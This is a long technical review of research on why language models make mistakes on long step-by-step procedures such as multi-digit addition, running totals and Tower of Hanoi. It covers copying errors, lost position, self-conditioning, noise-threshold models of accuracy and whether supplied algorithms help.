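The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so the answer, -1, becomes 96. A network can get this answer by subtracting 19 from the 18 in the written step, or by going back to the question and doing the multiplication and subtraction together. If all the training examples are correct, both methods give the same answers, so nothing in the data favours either one.

Wang and colleagues tested which method a network had learned by replacing the 18 with a random number and checking whether the answer changed. With error-free training data it changed essentially every time, so the network was using the written step. They think training favours the simpler method, and using the written step takes one operation instead of two. In support of this, when the question was more complicated to work from, networks kept using the written step even when more of the steps in their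 training data were wrong.

Errors in the training data could reverse this preference. Wang and colleagues put a random number into 1% of the questions and 10% of the written steps, but always kept the original answer. A network that relied on the written step could be right only about 90% of the time, while one that used the question directly could reach 99%. The networks first learned to use the step and reached about 90%, then switched to the question with further training and reached about 99%. They still wrote the step, but it no longer affected the answer.

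Between these two stages, the networks used both sources. When the question and the step agreed, the networks gave the answer that both supported. When the two disagreed, their outputs were spread almost evenly over all 97 possible answers. Wang and colleagues see this as an early form of self-checking. It also suggests another explanation for the effect of the planted errors in the addition prompt. A model that detects a conflict between the prompt's equations and the arithmetic it has learned may follow neither, and its accuracy will collapse just as it would if it had followed the false equations.

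Wang and colleagues also report that networks skip steps more when the question has a shortcut. The questions had the form (a - b) × c, the written step was d × c, where d is a - b, and the arithmetic wrapped around at 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and if c is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19. When c was 0, 2 or 19, changing the written step affected the network's answers less than on questions in general. The network also gave the right answer more often after writing a wrong step on these questions.

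This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. When c is 0, the written step d × 0 equals 0 for every value of d, so a network that relied entirely on the written step would give the same answer after any change to d, and would still be right after writing the wrong d. By simple counting, a random replacement for d leaves the correct result of d × c unchanged about 52% of the time on the shortcut questions and about 8% of the time on all questions. Some of the reported difference would therefore appear even if the network never skipped a step. The experiment with errors in the training data doesn't have this problem and is stronger evidence that networks can learn to ignore what they write.

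These networks had only three layers and learned a single task, so they differ greatly from a large model reading a prompt, and Wang and colleagues warn against generalizing too far. Still, the two conditions they identify are useful for thinking about addition. A network tends to use a written step when the step makes the rest of the problem much easier and no more accurate method is available. For 128 + 367, a large model has such a method, because it can probably recall or estimate the whole sum directly. For two 19-digit numbers, Codex had no good alternative, since it got only 9.5% of such sums right with a few-shot prompt. If it ever gave answers that didn't depend on its written steps, it more likely did so on short sums, where its few-shot accuracy was higher.

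## Which steps go wrong

Zhou and colleagues checked the 78 or so additions that Codex got wrong to find out which operations had failed. Codex never made a mistake in adding a column. Copying caused far more trouble:

| Operation | Correct in all questions | Correct in failed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the second number's remaining digits | 97.9% | 46% |
| Count the second number's digits | 99.0% | 76% |
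| Copy the answer so far | 99.1% | 78% |
| Turn the second number into a list | 99.2% | 79% |
| Copy the first number's remaining digits | 99.6% | 88% |
| Count the first number's digits | 99.6% | 88% |
| Turn the first number into a list | 99.6% | 90% |
| Put the new digit into the answer | 99.7% | 91% |
| Work out the new carry | 99.8% | 95% |
| Take the last digit of the second number | 99.9% | 96% |
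| Take the last digit of the first number | 99.9% | 97% |
| Add the column, copy the carry or find the larger digit count | 100% | 100% |

Codex miscopied digits of the second number in 42 of the 78 failed questions. Many runs contained more than one kind of mistake.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Codex was reliable at operations it could do in a single step, such as adding two digits and a carry, and struggled with those that take several, such as copying a whole list. Part of the difference is that Codex did much more copying than adding. If the numbers were about as long as their answers, it copied about 146,000 digits of the second number during the test and added only about 21,000 columns. It made mistakes copying the second number in 42 runs, or roughly one for every 3,500 digits. At that rate it would have got about six column sums wrong, but it got none wrong, so copying the second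 number does seem to have been harder than adding. For the first number, the error rate was closer to one in 16,000 digits. At that rate we would expect only about one wrong sum, so getting none wrong is unsurprising.

Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the second number led to so many more errors, although Codex copied both in the same way. Codex may have mixed up the second number's list with the very similar one it had just written for the first.

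Copying was the largest source of error in the finished prompt, but Codex did even worse without the copied lists.

### Why the early steps failed most

Zhou and colleagues also recorded where the first mistake occurred in each failed run. Most first mistakes came early, when the lists of remaining digits are longest. In a sum of two 19-digit numbers, the first nine of the 19 steps contain 71% of the digits that Codex has to copy from the two numbers. Codex also turns the numbers into lists before it adds the first column, so any mistakes in that conversion are necessarily early.

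The examples in the addition prompt stop after four columns, but Codex made fewer mistakes as it moved past the fourth column of a long sum. This counts against one simple explanation of failure on long inputs, that a model makes few mistakes until it has taken more steps than the examples did. If that were right, Codex should have started failing at the fifth column.

Unfamiliar length could still matter because Codex has to copy a list of 19 digits, much longer than any list in the prompt, at the very first step. The lists shrink to familiar lengths as the run goes on. Early mistakes could therefore occur because longer lists give more chances to slip, or because each digit is harder to copy in an unusually long list. Telling these explanations apart would require the error rate per digit for lists of different lengths. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models also failed in the early steps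 of long parity problems, but they failed far more often than Codex did here, which makes occasional slips a more plausible explanation for Codex.

### Procedures of up to 95 steps

Copying keeps every value close to the place where the model needs it. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested what happens when a model must reach further back. They gave 15 open models 55,000 arithmetic procedures, each with two inputs and between 5 and 95 steps. Here is one of their short examples, with the results added in brackets:

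```
S1 = 8, S2 = 7
Step 1: S3 = S1 + S2   (15)
Step 2: S4 = S3 - S2   (8)
Step 3: S5 = S4 - S2   (1)
Step 4: S6 = S4 - S2   (1)
Step 5: S7 = S2 + S5   (8)
Return S7
```

There is no worked example, so this isn't an algorithmic prompt, but each step has only one reading. Look-back is how many steps back a step must reach for a value it needs. Step 5 uses S5, which the model computed two steps earlier. At the highest setting, a step could use any of the last seven values. (The setting seems to control only one of the two values in a step, since the example above, which has a look-back of 2, also uses the second input throughout.)

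The models' first answers were right, on average, for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. On procedures that mixed all four operations, raising look-back from one step to seven lowered accuracy by a further 23.85 percentage points. This supports copying values forward at each step, as the addition prompt does.

Panda and colleagues describe three main ways in which a run departs from the procedure. A missing answer means that the output contains no answer in the required tags. A premature answer comes before the model has written out the steps. In the third case, which they call under-execution, the model writes fewer steps than the procedure has. The models differed greatly in which of these became more common:

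| Model | First answer right, all lengths | Fall in runs with an answer, 5 to 95 steps | Fall in runs with the exact number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 13.3 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 12.5 points | 12.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3% | 12.1 points | 20.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6% | 4.4 points | 54.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7% | 60.8 points | 57.0 points |

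Qwen3-4B nearly always gave an answer, but on long procedures it often left out steps. The distilled DeepSeek model frequently gave no answer. Across all 15 models, accuracy fell by 43 points between the shortest and longest procedures, and the share of runs with an answer fell by about 25 points. Missing answers thus account for about 25 of the 43 points, and wrong answers for the other 18.

Models almost never replaced a wrong first answer with the right one. Counting a run as correct if any of its answers was right raised average accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, or about one in 2,000 of the runs without a correct first answer. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which lists self-correction among what failures "often involve". But the measure covers only tagged answers, so it would miss corrections a model made in its working before answering.

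Once a model has given an answer, working through the steps correctly may not change it. In one printed run, Mistral 7B first answered 12 to the example above, then worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and finally gave 12 again. In one run on the same problem, Olmo 3 answered 42, the number Panda and colleagues' instructions use to show the answer format.

### What the averages hide

Three small models averaged below 4% accuracy, and excluding them raises the average over all lengths from 33% to 41%. They don't explain why accuracy declines as procedures get longer, because a model that starts near zero can't fall much further. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, two of the three largest models, each lost more than 55 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. Panda and colleagues didn't test any commercial frontier models, and they ran each setting only once.

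Their evidence about skipped steps is weaker than their evidence about accuracy. They counted steps by searching the output for the word "Step" and a number, without checking the values in each step. In one correct run, Olmo 3 also numbered the two inputs as steps, which would make seven steps where the procedure has five. A missing step also isn't always a calculation error. In the example above, nothing uses S6, so a model that skips step 4 still gets the right answer, although the instructions forbid skipping steps.

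The instructions also conflict, because they require the model to show every intermediate step but to output only the tagged answer. The best performer, gpt-oss-120b, often obeyed the second instruction by answering immediately, which helps explain why its number of visible steps hardly changed. It may also have worked through the steps in hidden reasoning.

Some of the problems are poor tests of following steps for other reasons. In the addition-only procedures, the largest correct result is about 9,560, roughly the result of starting near 100 and adding a number near 100 another 95 times. A model can replace all those steps with one multiplication. The multiplication-only procedures require much harder arithmetic. Their results have up to 191 digits, and Panda and colleagues required a match to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on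 multiplication and division, so the overall decline partly reflects hard arithmetic. This affects the look-back comparison less, because every setting in it mixes the same operations.

### Wrong names in a parity problem

Finding which words in a run go wrong requires reading the steps. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (January 2026), Li, Li and colleagues did this for seven tasks and four open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Their prompts included worked examples in a fixed format, but the format followed how the models usually solved each task.

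One task was parity in words, the coin-flip puzzle, with 10 to 50 people. For each person, the model writes a line such as "Ethan flips the coin. (Coin becomes tails up.)" Li and colleagues listed eight possible mistakes, which include writing the wrong name, the wrong action or the wrong new state, and looked at the first one in each failed run. With 50 people, a single type of mistake dominated in every model:

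| Model | Correct | Most common first mistake | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 51.2% | Wrong name | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | Last state miscopied into the answer | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | Wrong name | 100% |

The figure for Qwen3-8B is based on very few failures. A wrong name means the model has lost its place in the list of people. It may then flip the coin correctly, but for the wrong person. The names mark each position, as the numbers did in Bueno and colleagues' marked sequences, but the model has to find the right name in the question each time. Llama 3 mostly failed in a different way. It tracked the coin correctly to the end and then reported the wrong side.

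Other tasks also went wrong mainly when the model had to retrieve information. When Qwen2.5 multiplied a three-digit number by a six-digit one, 96% of its failures began when it used the wrong digit or shifted a partial product by the wrong number of places, rather than when it calculated a product incorrectly. In long chains of additions and subtractions, it most often misread whether to add or subtract. One exception was a task that tracks movement through nested folders, where 93% of Llama 3's failures began with a miscalculated depth.

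As problems grew longer, the most common mistakes became much more frequent, while the rest changed little. This fits what happened with Codex. Making each calculation easy leaves the model with many values to find and copy.

### Competing signals inside the model

Li and colleagues then looked for the source of these mistakes in the models' attention heads. They compared cases where a model was about to write a wrong word with similar cases where it was about to write the right one. In Qwen2.5, largely the same later heads passed the answer on in both cases, and they carried signals for both the right and the wrong name. The earlier heads that prepared those signals were almost entirely different between the two cases.

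Li and colleagues tested whether these earlier heads caused the mistakes by setting each head's output to zero, one at a time. Removing any one of four particular heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. They conclude that the model can often find the right word, but that other heads raise the probability of a wrong one, sometimes enough to change the answer.

Li and colleagues also used this to correct models as they worked. Whenever a model was unusually uncertain about its next word, a small second model picked heads to switch off. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on parity from 48.3% to 60.4%. When the researchers gave the system the exact locations of the mistakes, accuracy rose to 81.2%. Replacing the model's first choice with another word improved parity accuracy only slightly, so choosing the right heads mattered.

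This is stronger evidence about causes than a count of errors, because Li and colleagues improved the model's output by changing something inside it. But it explains only part of the problem, since almost one in five parity problems stayed wrong even with perfect knowledge of where to intervene, and Llama 3 remained at 0% on multiplication. Li and colleagues first identified the heads from ten wrong and ten right predictions for each type of mistake, although the effect held on larger samples. Their suggestion that longer problems intensify the competition between heads is a hypothesis. They studied ordinary chains of thought in fairly small models, so larger models may fail for other reasons.

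### Losing the place, misapplying a rule and misfiring

A wrong word in a model's output can mean that the model has lost its place in the procedure, or that it is at the right step but has applied the rule wrongly. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) separates these two errors and adds a third, the misfire, in which a model uses a rule where none applies. In long addition, a misfire would be carrying a 1 from a column that adds up to only 7.

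A model receives a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. It must copy out the text with the replacements made, which involves no arithmetic. Kutomanov's program first lines up the answer with the correct text by matching identical lines, then checks individual words. Suppose the correct answer has seven lines and the model writes lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Comparing by line number would mark everything after the fourth line as wrong, while matching by content shows that the model went back once to repeat three lines and got all the others right.

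In an earlier set of 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, the model cut the text short in 423 answers and skipped a passage in 351. It returned to an earlier passage in 79 and got stuck repeating a line or word in 77. When it kept its place, it made 94.6% of the replacements correctly. It wrongly changed only 0.66% of the words it should have left alone, but there were so many such words that these errors outnumbered wrong replacements by about 33,000 to 29,000. At most 16% of the failures Kutomanov originally counted were wrong replacements made in the right place. These totals depend on the mix of easy and very hard requests, so they aren't typical error rates for the model.

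The main weakness differs between models. Kutomanov tested seven and estimated the answer lengths at which their ability to keep their place and their ability to apply the rules would each fall to 50%. Keeping the place had the shorter estimated length in GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, while applying the rules did in the other five models, from Google and NVIDIA. Several of these estimates, including all of those for the two OpenAI models, extend a fitted curve well beyond the lengths tested. All seven models were more likely to lose their place when a larger share of the words needed replacing.

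The results come from a single independent researcher, and the task lacks an essential feature of addition because no replacement depends on the result of an earlier one. A wrong carry makes the next digit wrong, but a wrong word need not affect the next replacement. The results are therefore better evidence about copying and keeping track of position than about carrying values forward.

Kutomanov also cites recent research on copying that suggests why models lose their place. Wen and colleagues think a model finds its position in a text by looking for a similar stretch of context, which would make repeated passages easy to confuse. When Guo and colleagues had Qwen3.5 copy a string of 300 identical characters, it produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. GPT-3 had similar trouble with repeated digits in 2022, so newer models have not entirely overcome this weakness.

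The table lists the departures from the procedure found in these studies. Only Li and colleagues tested a cause by changing something inside a model. The other causes are inferred from where and when the mistakes occur.

| Departure | Visible sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied list | A digit is missing, added or changed | Many digits to copy, with similar lists nearby |
| Lost place | A skipped or repeated passage, or the wrong name | Similar stretches of text, and attention heads that favour the wrong item |
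| Wrong earlier value | The right operation on the wrong number | Long look-back |
| Too few steps or an early answer | Missing step numbers, or an answer before the working | A long procedure, or conflicting instructions about the output |
| Missing answer | No final answer in the required format | Long working that never reaches an end |
| Misapplied rule | The right place but the wrong result | Many rules, or a hard calculation within one step |
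| Misfire | A change where no rule applies | Frequent use of the rules on nearby items |

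## How errors grow with the number of steps

In the simplest model of a long run, every step has the same probability p of being right, regardless of earlier steps. If a single mistake ruins the run, a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. The success rate falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising p by 0.9 percentage points therefore allows runs about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can hide large gains on long ones.

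With Zhou and colleagues' algorithmic prompt, Codex got 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right. The 19th root of 0.905 is about 0.995, which implies an average accuracy of 99.5% per column. Codex made most of its first mistakes in the early columns, where it had the longest lists to copy. At 38 digits, a constant error rate per column would give 82% accuracy, while a constant error rate per copied digit would give 68%, because doubling the length nearly quadruples the copying.

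The average error rate per step is also a poor guide to how many runs will be free of mistakes if mistakes cluster in certain runs. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and each run has 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs contain no mistake. But if half the inputs never cause errors and the other half cause them in 2% of steps, 57% of runs contain no mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^t as only a baseline for this reason and because a model can sometimes recover from an error.

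The estimate of p also depends on which runs researchers count. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, and the model called it 196 times in a fixed order, carrying four numbers from call to call. On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right, which implies 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20% and the implied accuracy per call to 99.2%. Nearly half of those 71 runs stopped within the first 24 calls, almost twice as many as a constant error rate would predict. Pai and Xian aborted some of the 71 during development, so the true success rate is probably above 20%, though certainly below 62%.

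### A running total with everything supplied

To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between -99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is -31 and "doubt" is -64, the totals are 88, 57 and -7.

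The researchers measured task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistake so far. They also measured turn accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the latest total follows correctly from the one before, even if that earlier total was wrong.

The models tested were Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion. They had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Turn accuracy fell as the run went on. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce Qwen3-32B's result, which doesn't fit its nearly perfect start.

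Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, although each family had at most four sizes to compare. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the individual operations weren't the difficulty. Accuracy declined slowly when models received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

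### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But even in these models, accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

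The measure would count a model as wrong if it corrected an earlier mistake and returned to the true total. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the result, because recovering the true total would require adding up to 100 numbers without writing anything down. In a separate test, none of the models without written reasoning could reliably add more than six.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same source, since in both cases the model continues the pattern in its context. If so, algorithmic prompting is inherently vulnerable to self-conditioning, because it relies on the model imitating the steps in its context, and after a while most of those steps are the model's own.

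Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, found a similar decline with a different kind of procedure. They gave models a list of rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", followed by one action per turn. In the smaller Qwen models, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. They attribute this to self-conditioning, but they didn't insert errors to test this, so the growing length of the text could also be the cause.

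The number of steps wasn't the only thing that affected accuracy in their task. With 40 states and two possible actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still right every time after 50 steps. With two states and 40 actions, its accuracy fell to about 50%, although both versions had 80 rules. Samiei and colleagues think the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. They describe accuracy in two ways, as a correct current state and as an unbroken series of correct states. If only the current state has to be correct, 50% is no better than guessing between the two states.

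A mistake can also persist when the model carries out every later step correctly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, process 400 records and number each answer. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. After 16 to 20 more steps, all 20 runs still had the extra 10. Each new number was one higher than the last, so the model was following the rule correctly from a wrong value. When Serval put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

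In the same runs, errors in copying a code and adding two numbers stayed at roughly 0.4% of steps, while errors in spotting a repeated record rose from 0.2% to 1.1% after step 200. The rise is partly due to the test's design, because repeats of records seen 150 or 300 steps earlier can occur only late in a run. A rising error rate may therefore mean that the later steps are harder rather than that the model is getting worse at the same step.

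### What thinking changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Sinha and colleagues' test when Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models work out each turn afresh, and their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

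Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't have this effect in Gemma 3. Asking the models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained mistakes. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped. This works for a running total because the last answer contains everything needed for the next step. Jojic and colleagues similarly hid old working in their sorting prompts.

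Errors in the context can still affect models that think before answering. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks and found that a failed attempt at a problem pulled later attempts towards similar errors. Frontier models got worse too, though less than small open ones. Labelling the attempt as incorrect generally didn't remove the effect. The failed attempt was a whole line of reasoning about the same problem, which may be harder to disregard than a list of old totals.

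Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number that they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. These were the limits for models of 2025:

| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 9,800 steps. But each estimate for these models comes from only 20 to 50 problems, so the limits are rough. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that the task gets easier when all the words are available together, because a model can then add the numbers in groups and in any order. In a second version, models had to multiply a series of small matrices, where the order matters. Without written reasoning they couldn't multiply even two,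 and thinking helped substantially, as it had in the first version.

Samiei and colleagues' results on thinking are less consistent. When they gave models two actions per turn instead of one, accuracy collapsed. Thinking restored much of it by letting the model write down the state between the two actions. But they write in their introduction that thinking doesn't resolve the collapse on more complex tasks.

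### Errors that build up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli offer a different account, in which accuracy can fall steeply with length even if no mistake makes another more likely. Their theory concerns tasks such as addition, where each step needs only a few tokens from the context. They propose that attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, which adds a small error to the internal vector the model uses to pick its next token. A longer context contains more irrelevant tokens, so the error grows.

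A small error in the vector does no harm, because the right token is still the closest match. Writing that token removes the error, as Nye and colleagues expected of scratchpads. The model chooses a wrong token only when the error at some step exceeds a threshold.

Three quantities describe the resulting curve:

- c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits or list items.
- q is the number of directions in which the error can plausibly push the vector, and roughly reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.
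- r is the noise rate. The product rc² is the average squared size of the largest error in a run, as a fraction of the squared threshold.

The predicted accuracy a is

```
a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)
```

where Γ is the gamma function, an integral from zero to infinity, and γ is the same integral stopped at its second argument. The ratio is the probability that q random errors, each drawn from a bell curve, have a combined size below the threshold. For q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 - exp(-1/(rc²)). The table below uses r = 0.0001 and compares this curve with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

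| Length c | Threshold model | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

The threshold model stays close to perfect for longer and then falls faster. Someone who tested only lengths up to 50 would have little warning of the drop. At very great lengths its decline slows down, and accuracy becomes proportional to c^(-q), so with q = 2 each doubling of length divides it by four. (The main text of the paper gives c^(-2q), but the formula and the paper's appendix both imply c^(-q).)

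The square in rc² comes from assuming that errors from different tokens push in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the squared error would grow in proportion to c instead. Raju and Netrapalli argue that errors can line up because the model applies the same slightly wrong attention parameters throughout and reads only a few kinds of token, such as the ten digits. Both versions fit their data equally well on average, so the data don't show which assumption is right. Raju and Netrapalli chose the squared version because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret.

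### Tests on eight tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with thinking on, using about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 per length. They published r and q for each task and model. The lengths below, at which accuracy would fall to 50%, are calculated from those values.

| Task | Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 66 items | 72 | 174 |
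| Repeatedly multiply and add, using two lists | 104 steps | 51 | 195 |
| Dynamic programming, with pseudocode | 90 numbers | 55 | 85 |
| Tower of Hanoi, with a rule for each move | 69 moves | 37 | 130 |
| Addition, any method | 20 digits | 19 | no good fit |
| Addition, prescribed method | 27 digits | 36 | 46 |
| Binary addition | 12 digits | 16 | 15 |
| Multiplication by 7869 | 8 digits | 8 | 12 |

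Several of these prompts supplied a procedure so that errors couldn't be blamed on the model failing to find one. In the dynamic programming task, the model had to choose numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. From 8, 0, 6, 9 it should choose 8 and 9. The prompt included complete pseudocode, which works backwards through the list and, at each number, compares the best total that includes the number with the best total that leaves it out.

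In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli used ten disks and labelled them in random order so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution. The prompt gave a rule for finding each move from its number. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, where the last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Each disk visits the pegs in a fixed cycle, which determines where it goes. Accuracy still fell steeply on long runs, and the formula fitted all three models.

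The formula clearly failed only on addition. When the models could choose their own method, Flash and R1 followed the curve, but Pro's accuracy varied with length in a way the formula couldn't describe. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for different lengths. They then prescribed a method without using the word "addition". The model had to split the numbers into digits, reverse both lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry and reverse the result. For 123 and 4567, the pairs add up to 10, 8, 6 and 4, carrying turns these into 0, 9, 6 and 4, and the answer is 4690.

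With this prompt, the curve fitted all three models' results. The change in Pro supports the idea that it had been switching methods, although Raju and Netrapalli don't report confirming this from its written reasoning. Pro's fitted q was 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions. A value that low also gives almost no plateau, and predicted accuracy has already fallen to about 95% at ten digits. The formula therefore describes Pro's results, but the explanation behind it fits them less well.

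The prescribed method also let Flash and R1 add longer numbers than their own methods did. It is less detailed than Zhou and colleagues' algorithmic prompt, because one instruction covers carrying through the whole list and the model doesn't have to write each carry.

### Other explanations for the same curves

Raju and Netrapalli take their results as evidence against claims that reasoning collapses on long problems or that transformers can't combine simple functions. A model can have the right procedure, carry it out correctly for many steps and still fail because of noise. This is relevant to the dispute over whether reasoning models really fail at Tower of Hanoi. The good fits make noise a plausible explanation, but they don't show that attention errors caused the mistakes, because the researchers inferred the noise from final answers and never measured attention inside a model.

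A curve with two adjustable parameters can also fit many smooth declines. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant error rate fits poorly, but they don't compare their formula with an error rate that rises along the run, as self-conditioning would predict. The evidence is mixed for the near-perfect plateau, which is the most distinctive part of their theory. When reversing short lists, Flash made more mistakes than the formula predicted. Testing a plateau precisely takes many samples, since even 200 correct answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of 1.5%.

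Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose such a rising rate. They gave models puzzles that require a series of moves to rearrange items, and GPT-4o solved 78% of those needing 10 moves, 34% of those needing 30 and under 10% of those needing more than 50. A constant error rate that matches the 78% would predict 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50. In their model, each step has a basic error rate plus an amount that grows with its position:

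```
error at step d = e + kd
chance of no error in m steps ≤ exp(-em - km(m+1)/2)
```

Their parameters correspond to e = 0.02 and k = 0.001, which give 77%, 34% and 10% for the three lengths. They attribute the increase to attention becoming less focused as the text grows, so both theories trace mistakes to attention. But in theirs, the chance of a mistake rises gradually from the first step, with no threshold that protects short runs.

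This evidence also has gaps. Guo and colleagues estimated e and k from overall accuracy, not from errors at individual steps. The models also had to find the moves themselves, so puzzles that need more moves may be harder to plan. The spread of attention the researchers measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase they needed to explain. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the relevant tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

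More than one of these explanations could be true. Attention errors could cause the first mistake, and self-conditioning could make the next one more likely. Scoring only the final answer can't separate these effects, since a single mistake counts as a failure. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it varied a possible cause directly, by planting errors, and measured the effect. But it covered only one task and mostly used models that answered without thinking.

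### Tagging digits with powers of x

If models make mistakes because they attend to the wrong tokens, marking each token more clearly should help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this for multiplication by having the model turn each number into a polynomial, with a different power of x for each digit's place. For example, 34 × 25 becomes (3x + 4)(2x + 5), which multiplies out to 6x² + 23x + 20. Carrying from right to left then gives 850. The powers of x serve the same purpose as the position labels and markers that helped GPT-3 with long sums in 2022.

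Flash did better with this prompt than either model did with the plain one. Its fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. The length at which it got half the problems right, calculated as in the table, rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro with the plain prompt.

The tags may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompt also changed other things. With the plain prompt, the model multiplies the long number by one digit at a time, which produces long intermediate results. With the polynomial method, it multiplies pairs of single digits and writes each coefficient on its own line. The new prompt also includes two instructions to check conversions carefully. Raju and Netrapalli tested it only on Flash. Measuring the tags' contribution would require removing only the powers of x while keeping the method and the instructions to check.

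## Whether a supplied algorithm helps reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they know most textbook procedures from training, so a prescribed algorithm might add little. It can help when the model would otherwise use a worse method, as Raju and Netrapalli found when DeepSeek R1 added long numbers. But Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found no such benefit on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). The models failed at about the same number of disks with an algorithm in the prompt as without it. In a later revision that replies to critics, they reported the same result for a second puzzle, Checker Jumping.

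### Two puzzles, with and without an algorithm

In Checker Jumping, n red checkers stand at the left of a row and n blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them, and the two colours must change places. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker can slide into the empty cell beside it or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solutions have these lengths:

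| n | Tower of Hanoi with n disks, 2^n - 1 moves | Checker Jumping with n of each colour, (n + 1)^2 - 1 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 168 |

The reasoning models in the study were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves. A simulator checked each move, and a single illegal one made the answer wrong. Without a supplied algorithm, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and in Checker Jumping at about four checkers of each colour.

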